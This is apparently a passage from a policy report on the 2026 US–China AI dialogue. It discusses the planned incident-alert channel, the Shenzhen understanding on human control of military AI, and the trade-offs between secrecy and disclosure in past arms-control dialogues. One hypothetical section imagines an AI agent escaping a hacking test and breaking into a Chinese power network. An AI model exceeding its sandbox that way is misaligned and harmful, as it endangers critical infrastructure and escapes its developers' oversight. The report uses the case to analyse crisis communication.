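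Besides Mythos, Trump's planned visit to Beijing that month was probably also a cause, since both governments wanted results to announce. Trump was ambivalent. After meeting Xi, he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to talk about guardrails with a competitor, and then that "we want to have some guardrails".

The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no matching announcement at the time, and Bessent's television interview remained the main American account of the talks' purpose.

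### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Bessent was already leading the trade negotiations with China, and the AI talks became part of them. His Chinese counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for trade talks with the United States. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters on the change, gives the practical reason that the trade teams already had a relatively frequent and stable channel after many rounds of talks.

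The arrangement gives the AI talks access to both presidents, which the Geneva talks lacked. But the Treasury has little experience of AI and Bessent has a small staff, as Asia Society points out. Chinese trade officials also cannot give orders to the security agencies or the army. The naval talks of the 1970s worked well partly because the officers on both sides knew how to handle ships. Two trade delegations share much less knowledge of how an AI system might fail.

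Bessent's public statements in September combined rivalry with caution. Early in the month he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 20 September, after weekend talks with He in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (ABC News, 2026, *Bessent*). These positions are compatible, because a government can want to win a race and still want to know when its rival has had a serious accident.

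Xinhua's report on the same meeting mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Four days later, according to Global Times, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, during the eighth round of trade consultations. The revived AI talks therefore began as one agenda item in tariff negotiations.

### The September texts, line by line

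Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the foreign ministry's English text.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
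| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

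The sentences are so alike that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses it. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Others usually use it to mean AI far beyond human ability, so Chinese officials had good reason to avoid it. Adopting it could have suggested that the dialogue covered only such systems, or that the Chinese officials expected them soon.

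The difference could matter if an ordinary model causes an incident. By the Trump administration's definition, that would be an SI incident, but an official using the term in its older sense might conclude that the channel did not apply.

The two texts also differ slightly on the date. "In November" fixes the month, while "by November" sets a deadline and would have allowed an earlier meeting. The Korea Times article, from the South Korean agency Yonhap, took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen that month. A separate Xinhua report spoke of the "next round", which sounds more like a session of officials. (Both texts also call it the "next exchange", so the New York talks presumably counted as the first.)

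Neither text names a head of delegation, sets a minimum number of meetings after November or states what the participants may disclose. The two presidents also differed in tone. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

### Bessent's speech

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China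 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Bessent also described the incident channel more precisely than he had in September, when he spoke of incidents that could affect national security without saying whose models he meant. He now said that either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the text released by the Treasury.

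If the November version is right, an alert would resemble a missile launch notice, in which the country that knows what is happening notifies the other. Under the 2013 US–Russian cyber arrangement, the victim had to inquire first. A warning from the country where the model originated should be more accurate, but that country may find it harder to send because it would have to admit that the model came from there.

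### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they also discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The article does not list the guardrails, so the phrase is best read as a statement of intent.

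A more specific claim came from Bessent, who was at the summit. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
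- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are quite different commitments. A warship's defences may fire automatically at an incoming missile because a human would be too slow. The first version appears to rule that out, but the third does not, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since a person might approve every target or only switch the system on.

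The Shenzhen understanding seems broader than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because it covers conventional weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. The White House published the Lima wording in a formal readout the day the presidents met, while the Shenzhen understanding is known only from an interview that Bessent, a participant, gave while defending the results of the trip. His account is broadly credible, because China has its own reasons to favour human control and Xi has publicly called for it. The exact terms will stay uncertain until the governments publish an agreed text.

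### Did the November session take place?

There is no clear public sign that officials held a separate AI session in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still due as of 17 November. The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne after the summit covers the military understanding, chips and tariffs but doesn't mention an AI session. Neither government appears to have announced such a session by early December.

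The two sides may have met quietly, or they may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The second possibility fits Bessent's statement before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue. A conversation on 19 November would also fit the timing in both September texts. But presidents do not compare evaluation procedures, so it would not have been the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described nine days earlier.

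Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting in Miami in mid-December. Neither government appears to have announced an AI session there. The two leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. The same officials handle both AI and tariffs, so time spent on tariffs will leave them less for AI.

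### What is not public about the incident channel

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz, but much more is known about how that link worked. Four basic features of the new channel are not public:

- the threshold, meaning how serious an incident must be before a government should send an alert;
- the staff, meaning which office in each capital sends and receives messages, and whether anyone is on duty at night;
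- the contents, meaning what an alert must tell the other side;
- the follow-up, meaning whether the recipient must reply, how soon, and what it may ask for.

The governments may have settled some of these points privately, or they may not have started. They have a fair reason to keep parts of a threshold secret, since disclosure could reveal what each government can detect, but it is less clear why they would need to hide which office answers.

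### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent on hacking exercises. An error in the test setup leaves the agent with internet access. The agent breaks into a rented server abroad and, through it, into the network of a power company in southern China. The American company discovers this at nine on a Friday evening in California, when it is midnight in Washington and early Saturday afternoon in Beijing. Chinese engineers have already noticed an intruder and traced part of its route to the United States.

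The first difficulty is deciding whether an incident that has not yet caused damage is serious enough to report. If an incident counts as serious only when it causes damage, Washington will send its warning after the damage is done. If every escape from a test counts, the channel may fill with minor reports and its users may stop reading them closely. The company also has to decide whether to call the government while it is still working out what happened. An agreed rule, such as reporting any unauthorized access to a power, water or hospital network, would save hours of argument.

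Somebody in Washington must then send the alert. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but the government's model testers are at CAISI, and other agencies handle infrastructure attacks and foreign intelligence. In Beijing, a message sent to He's trade office on a Saturday might not reach the police who protect the power network, let alone the army. The nuclear risk reduction centres solve this problem by keeping watch officers on duty at all times.

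At a minimum, the US message would state that an American company's model had entered a Chinese network by accident and that the US government had not ordered the intrusion. Chinese officials could do little with that alone and might not believe it. They would also need the times of the intrusion, the server addresses and a way to cut the model off.

The Chinese side would also want to know how the agent got in. It may have used an unknown flaw in software that American power companies also run, so explaining the flaw before it was repaired would give China a way into those networks. The two governments could agree to send alerts in stages, first sharing the information needed to stop the intrusion, then details of the flaw once a repair was ready. They would have to arrange this in advance, because they would not negotiate it well during an emergency.

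The last gap concerns how Beijing responds to the alert. It could acknowledge it, demand the company's name and records, or denounce the United States on television, while Chinese military hackers might be preparing to retaliate. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that AI-related cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". An alert helps only if it reaches the people who might make that mistake, and Washington would not know whether it had unless Beijing was obliged to reply.

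The follow-up rules would also affect whether Washington sent the alert at all. If American officials expected Beijing to treat it as a confession, they might wait for the company's lawyers before sending it. The US Navy avoided a similar problem under the Incidents at Sea Agreement by treating complaints sent through attachés as separate from diplomatic protests. The new channel could have a rule that an alert is not an admission of fault.

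Beijing would have to consider whether the story was true, because a government could break into a network deliberately and, if caught, blame a runaway model. The recipient could not tell an honest warning from a cover story without a right to ask questions and see some evidence.

The channel may also work less well for warnings from China to the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. If criminals in a third country used an altered Chinese model to shut down an American hospital, its developer might know nothing about it, and Beijing could not give a prompt warning. It is also unclear whether this would count as an incident involving one of China's "own" models. A channel built around each country's own models could therefore leave the United States sending most of the alerts, and that arrangement might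 not last long politically.

### What each side wants from the talks

The former American officials who hope to learn about Chinese risks from the dialogue have a good case, because even a guarded delegation reveals something by who is in it and what they ask. Asia Society, for example, is watching whether the delegation includes Zeng Yi, a respected Chinese AI safety researcher, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side.

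Supporters disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines, for instance on AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for now. They want specialists to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its conduct depend on concessions from the other.

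Their approach has one clear advantage, because talks that involve no bargaining cannot collapse over a failed bargain. It also limits what the talks can achieve. A company that believes a safety test will set it back months in the race is unlikely to adopt the test just because officials have discussed it. The incident channel lies between these positions, since it requires both sides to act but does not require them to change their models.

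Sceptics fear that safety talks will delay American companies. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks that would help China catch up, and in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. This objection applies less to an alert channel, which delays nobody, than to testing before release, where an exchange of good practice could become pressure for a formal approval system. According to Asia Society, some people already see the voluntary American review of advanced models as a step towards licensing.

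Another concern is that the dialogue could leak American technology. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington can easily take this as a request for the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models off the agenda entirely. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some safety methods are easier to share than others, as is also true of nuclear safety.

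### China and the United Nations

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the UN should be the "main channel", but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

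If the talks moved on to shared standards, China would probably want to take these to the UN or its own organization. That could cause trouble, because the Trump administration might not follow. It need not obstruct the incident channel, since two governments can warn each other about an accident without anyone else's permission. Some Chinese experts already put practical cooperation first. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua researcher argues that cooperation should exist alongside competition and calls it remarkable that the two countries went so long without official talks.

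### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society analysis, which predates the September summit, argues that distrust is only part of the problem. In both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with the authority to make decisions about them. The analysis calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing models, and five major developers have agreed to let it evaluate theirs. However, it cannot stop a release, and it is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

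Other agencies each have some of what the dialogue needs. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking, but a spy agency is an awkward choice to open talks with China. Since April 2024 the Department of Energy's nuclear security arm and its laboratories have run secret tests of Anthropic's models to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A presidential order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order focuses on hacking, and companies may decline.

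China divides authority just as widely. The internet regulator registers AI services and requires security assessments, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the police and state security ministries handle cyber threats. The foreign ministry represents China at international meetings but cannot direct any of these bodies. China's closest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

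MacCarthy and Schonander report a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, to the talks. Cai sits on the party commissions for national security and the internet, so he could get more agencies to comply than a diplomat could. He would still need specialists with him, as would an American counterpart of equal rank.

Asia Society argues that neither government has an agency with both the knowledge to define a serious AI incident and the power to make others accept the definition, which is partly why the alert threshold is unclear. One possible starting point is the risk framework that Chinese standards bodies revised in September 2025, which grades AI risks and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. American officials could ask which of its grades should trigger an alert without adopting the framework.

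The argument applies less well to the channel itself. Watch officers can pass on a missile notice without designing missiles or deciding policy, and a small office in each capital could do the same for AI. The argument applies much more to the exchange of testing methods, which requires people who understand the tests and have permission to discuss them. Asia Society expected the whole process to take at least one to two years, and suggested that the misuse of AI to make nuclear, radiological or biological weapons may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants other groups to acquire that ability. Hacking is harder because each side suspects the other of doing it.

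### Chip controls and the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Afterwards Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called its second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the presidents met.

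MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks. They oppose any deal that would give China better chips in return for restricting its open models, and they think the United States should not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire wants tighter chip controls but agrees that the talks should not cover them. Keeping the two separate would protect both the controls and the talks, since China could not demand chips in exchange for a warning, and Washington would not have to defend its controls each time it wanted to discuss an accident.

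The choice of negotiators makes this separation difficult. The Chinese side raised chip restrictions in Geneva, when diplomats ran the talks. Trade officials are even more likely to raise them, since bargaining over such restrictions is part of their job. According to Fudan University's analysis, the dialogue is likely to lean towards trade issues and export controls. To Beijing, American proposals for safety tests can look like another attempt to slow Chinese AI, after the chip restrictions.

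Chip controls may also discourage China from using the incident channel. A frank alert about a Chinese model could reveal how capable it is and prompt questions about which chips trained it. American officials who want tighter controls could use the answer as evidence. Unless the two sides agree to limit how they use information from alerts, a Chinese official has good reason to report late or leave out the most useful details.

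American controls now sometimes cover models as well. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with safeguards released three days earlier. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. American and British testers could examine the same unreleased model and compare results, but the Americans would probably have to describe their methods to their Chinese counterparts without letting them try those methods on the most important models.

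So far the controls have not stopped the talks. Xi met Trump three days after the November measures and, according to Bessent, agreed to the understanding on military AI. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the talks can survive such controls, because both presidents also had a tariff truce to protect and another summit planned for December. The next dispute over chips may come when no summit is due, and the September texts do not require either government to meet again after November.

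## What is kept secret, what is disclosed, and to whom

The September 2026 texts on the US–China AI dialogue set no rules about what its participants may disclose. Earlier channels varied widely in openness. The arms control commission of the 1970s could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed, whereas the American and British AI institutes published their test scores. Political scientists have argued for and against secrecy in such talks, mostly from models of bargaining, and their arguments can be partly tested against the record of these dialogues.

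### Why negotiators want privacy

*Open-door or closed-door?*, by David Stasavage, models negotiations in which the public cannot be sure whose interests its negotiators serve. If the public can watch the talks, a negotiator can prove his loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a softer one would get a better result, and talks between two such negotiators are more likely to fail. In private talks, a negotiator cannot impress the public by taking a hard line, but the public also finds it harder to hold its officials to account, which Stasavage treats as a real drawback.

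*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar result by assuming that negotiators worry about looking incompetent. Their employers want to know how well the negotiators can judge what the other side will accept. When the employers can watch, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to seem more skilled than they are.

The naval reviews support this argument. At the 1988 meeting, Vice Admiral Mustin could privately concede the Soviet point about the Black Sea. Opening the meeting might not have helped the public much anyway. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which draws on three decades of records from the Council of the European Union, argues that when formal meetings become public, negotiators have reason to move sensitive subjects to informal settings. They may then read out statements in the formal meeting and negotiate over lunch.

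Eric Min, a political scientist who has studied declassified documents on crisis diplomacy, warns that talks that begin between national leaders are less likely to stay private and more likely to become public posturing. He was writing about Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, but the US–China AI dialogue also began with presidential announcements, before lower officials had settled the details.

Privacy may also help a leader to back down. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that when a leader gives in to a public threat, his domestic audience sees it as surrender, so a private threat is easier to give in to. Many theorists hold that only public threats are credible, because a leader who fails to carry one out will look weak at home. In Kurizaki's model, private threats are less credible but can work just as well, with less risk of an unnecessary war.

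A survey experiment, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), asked Americans to judge how determined governments were to fight in imaginary crises. Respondents found public threats slightly more convincing than private ones. But the experiment tests only whether people believe a threat, and Kurizaki's argument depends at least as much on how easily the other leader can give in.

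The dialogues provide mixed evidence on whether governments need secrecy to make concessions without losing face. In the 1970s, the Soviets stopped suspicious radar tests after being questioned privately, and never had to explain themselves. In 2015, however, a public threat of sanctions helped to produce China's promise on commercial hacking. China could save face without secrecy because it could present the promise as mutual.

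A government that has caught another breaking the rules may keep quiet because disclosing the intelligence would reveal how the government obtained it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international organization can help if it can keep secrets, because it can examine the evidence and act on it without passing it on. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence with such organizations is risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

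This argument applies less well to talks between two rivals. American officials can show a photograph to international inspectors without showing it to the government under suspicion, but in the Standing Consultative Commission they were talking to that government directly. Keeping journalists out did not hide American sources from Moscow, so the Americans had to protect those sources by telling the Soviets less. The need to protect sources is therefore a reason to limit what the other government is told, but only sometimes a reason to keep the public uninformed.

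Carnegie and Carson also argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken the rules, because other countries learn that cheating is common and feel more threatened by it. This is a serious concern for an agreement with many members. An agreement between two governments has no third member to discourage, but public accusations can still turn a legislature against it.

### What secrecy costs

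Officials who negotiate in private may serve themselves or their friends. In a model by Malis and Smith (2021), a leader makes concessions to a foreign power in return for a visit that will impress people at home. Because the talks are closed, a domestic rival sees the visit but only sometimes the concession. The model does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to look closely at dialogues that leaders announce at summits. Closed talks can also benefit private interests, as campaigners suspected of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council.

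A private deal between two governments may harm other countries. The World Trade Organization encourages governments to settle disputes in private consultations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade flows in disputes since 1995, argues that this privacy lets the two parties make deals that disadvantage others. Agranov and Tergiman, in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, found something similar in a laboratory, where subjects competed for favours through private messages. Outcomes became more equal when the experimenters made all messages public. People dividing money in an experiment are very different from diplomats, but the result helps to explain why allies worry about meetings they cannot attend.

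Secrecy also makes it easy to claim progress. In 2016 the Chinese co-chair of the cybercrime dialogue claimed "tangible results", but an official could have said the same without having any. According to an event report from Tufts University, secrecy that lasts too long can leave the public feeling blindsided by a deal, and ratification can falter as a result. It also invites leaks, true or false, from people who want to influence the talks.

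Finally, an unwritten understanding may not outlast the people who reached it. Privacy makes it easier for leaders to retreat from a position, but also for their successors to abandon a promise. If the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no written text, future American and Chinese officials will have little to cite if they want to hold the other country to it.

### When monitoring reveals too much

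Besides deciding what outsiders should learn, the two governments have to decide how much to show each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this second decision is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 4 by cheating on an agreement and loses 8 if the other side catches it, but keeps the 4 either way. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 4 − 8p on average, which is zero when p is 0.5. Monitoring must therefore catch cheating at least 50% of the time to make it unprofitable.

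Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to each side. If monitoring at that level exposes secrets worth 3, each side still gains 2 and the agreement survives. If it exposes secrets worth 6, each side loses 1 and would do better to refuse. Weaker monitoring would expose less, but cheating would then be worthwhile. The table adds a case in which satellites or spies provide enough information without inspections. The historical examples come from Coe and Vaynman, but the numbers are hypothetical and not theirs.

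| Source of the 50% | Cost in secrets | Net value to each side | Result | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Satellites or spies | 0 | 5 | Agreement without inspections | SALT I; battleship limits between the world wars |
| Limited inspections | 3 | 2 | Agreement with inspections | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
| Intrusive inspections | 6 | −1 | No agreement | Iraq before the 2003 war |

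Coe and Vaynman's own model has many rounds, in each of which a government may try to arm in secret. An agreement that relies only on satellites and spies is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value that the agreement creates, G is what new weapons are worth to the cheat compared with punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ reduces the value of later rounds. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which rises with better detection. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which rises when the weapons would change the balance of power more.

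Inspections increase openness, but the inspecting government must not learn so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to make cheating unattractive, but no more than the inspected side can safely allow. If making cheating unattractive requires more openness than that, no agreement is possible.

Iraq is their starkest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of these sites, which many American officials took as proof that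 it was hiding weapons.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to limit what missile inspections would reveal. The United States first proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and in any place, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the second round of talks, from 1985, the Americans proposed inspecting a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing details of permitted ones. The narrower inspections made some cheating harder to detect, but both governments considered the risk acceptable.

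Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that governments would always reach an agreement if this trade-off did not exist. That conclusion follows from their model, which treats each government as a single actor, but the history of the dialogues counts against it. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years although satellites had found the radar without any inspection, and New START collapsed even though both sides had accepted inspections. Safe monitoring makes an agreement possible, but governments may still have other reasons to reject or leave it.

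Coe and Vaynman suggest that better satellites and more open societies should make the trade-off easier, as might a neutral inspector who reports only whether a country is complying. The infiltrated teams in Iraq show the weakness of relying on such an inspector. Technology may not help either, because small satellites and AI can make monitoring both more effective and more useful for espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. An article in War on the Rocks applies the trade-off to checking agreements on AI. It adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable, and that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint if it could give one country a lasting monopoly.

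Most of the dialogues discussed here set no limits on weapons, but they face a milder form of the same problem. When a government must explain how it detected an intrusion or why an AI system failed, a rival might learn from the explanation. That risk does not justify hiding from the public information the rival already has, unless a terrorist group or another government could also use it.

### Six arrangements

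Governments have used six main arrangements to divide information among these audiences, often several at once.

| Arrangement | The other government learns | The legislature learns | The public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks with an agreed public text | What delegates say in the room | The text, plus any briefing | The text |
| Separate readouts | What delegates say in the room | The readouts, plus any briefing | Two summaries, which may differ |
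| Data exchanged but not published | The data | Sometimes the data | That the exchange happened |
| Confidential briefings to legislatures | Nothing new | What officials choose or the law requires | Little or nothing |
| Delayed declassification | Its rival's internal papers, years later | The same papers | The same papers |
| Joint technical papers | Shared methods and results | Published results | Published results |

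An agreed text fails when the two sides use it to hide a disagreement, as the EU and the United States did over their minerals talks in 2024. Outsiders can detect this by comparing successive texts. A project described in the same words each year, or dropped without explanation, has probably run into trouble.

When governments issue separate readouts, each can claim what suits it. A result that appears in only one readout is the best warning of this, as after the US–China crisis communications talks of November 2026. Matching readouts are better evidence of agreement, but even near-identical wording can hide a difference, as it did in the September texts on AI.

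### The India–Pakistan lists

Every January, India and Pakistan exchange data that neither publishes. The practice dates from the 1980s, when Pakistan feared an air attack on its nuclear sites. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might attempt a similar strike. Pakistan warned that it would strike Indian sites in return. In December 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and three rounds of talks turned the promise into a treaty, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024).

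The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack Against Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, has three articles. The first forbids any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other country's nuclear installations. The second requires each government to tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and "whenever there is any change". The third deals with ratification.

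India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities on 1 January 1992. On 1 January 2026, officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). India counted this as the 35th exchange in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). The two countries had been in open conflict less than eight months earlier (Husain, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*, 2026).

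Pakistan's announcement gives the date, places and legal basis of the exchange, but neither the sites nor their number. Mehmood thinks the publicity is useful because it reminds hostile audiences in both countries that the rivalry has limits. He also sees the exchange as a quiet way to communicate when other channels have closed, which is plausible for 2026. But outsiders can confirm only that the lists were exchanged, because the announcement would be the same whether the lists were complete or misleading.

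Sources disagree on what the lists cover. Mehmood writes that they include both military and civilian sites, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes them as lists of civilian facilities. The treaty's definition includes enrichment plants and any installation containing nuclear material, which supports Mehmood's account. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the definition unclear and notes that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. A week after the first exchange, anonymous Pakistani officials told a news agency that India had left out important sites.

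Mehmood argues that an incomplete list would not break the treaty, because the text does not require the governments to list every site. This is a generous reading, since a duty to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" would normally mean all of them, and Pakistan's 2026 announcement describes the duty as covering those within the treaty's definition. Still, the exchange may have lasted partly because neither government has to reveal its most sensitive site to take part. But if one government leaves a site off its list, the other may not know that its promise not to attack covers that site.

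Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy expert, considers the exchange of lists largely symbolic now that satellites can find most such sites. Mehmood replies that satellites can miss or misread a site, and that finding one by satellite involves no promise not to attack it. But that promise would hold without the lists. In practice, the other side's commanders can use the lists to see exactly where the promise applies. Whether they load the coordinates into their targeting plans is also secret, and Mehmood can only presume that they do.

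The agreement also has no forum for raising doubts. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared that this would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave way in 1988. Mehmood proposes a consultative commission for this purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggested adding 50 or 75 major dams to each list, which should be easy because both countries already report their large dams to an international body.

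Outsiders would notice if a government missed the 1 January exchange of lists, accused the other of leaving out a site, or attacked a site, but not if the lists gradually became less complete.

### What legislatures learn

Confidential briefings let elected representatives check a dialogue without informing the public or the rival. They fail when officials choose what to report, a worry Senator Glenn had about the arms control commission in 1979. Legislators may not know what officials have left out, and secrecy rules limit what they can say about what they were told.

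The United States has tried to deal with this by law. Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in 1972, after discovering that presidents had made military agreements without its knowledge. The act originally covered only binding agreements, so the government could avoid it by making a non-binding one. Congress closed part of that gap in 2022. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out the rules:

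- Each month the State Department must give congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of new agreements, and of non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy.
- The chair of either committee, or its senior member from the minority party, can bring another document under the act by asking for it in writing.
- The department must publish most texts within 120 days of their taking effect. Classified material and certain military matters are among the exceptions.

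The second rule has already led to a disclosure. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for the text of the arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the department included it in its report for May. For sensitive matters, the department can put part of the required information in a classified annex, according to a Senate committee's explanation in the Congressional Record (2022).

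Two gaps in the act matter for standing dialogues. First, it exempts non-binding documents that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The planned US–China memorandum on military crisis communication would probably fall outside the act if it is non-binding and the Pentagon signs it on its own authority. Second, the act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but does not clearly require this for non-binding ones. An oral understanding between presidents on military AI could therefore fall outside the act.

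The AI incident channel is a better candidate, and outsiders can work out from the act when any text should be published. If officials completed a written text at the September summit, Congress should have received it by the end of October. If the text took effect on 25 September, the State Department should publish it by 23 January 2027 unless an exception applies. If nothing appears by then, the department may be late or relying on an exception, or there may be no text beyond the public lists of results.

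Disclosure is sometimes late. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 311 agreements and non-binding documents that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. The auditors estimated that the department met the publication deadline 53% of the time, though it did better with non-binding documents, at 78%.

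Missing documents are a harder problem than late ones. The department does not ask other agencies to confirm that they have reported everything, so the auditors could not be sure that the 311 were all there was. The auditors recommended asking for this confirmation, but the department rejected the recommendation. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026), a former lawyer in the department's treaty office, says he thinks the request is reasonable. He observes that officials advance their careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for reporting them.

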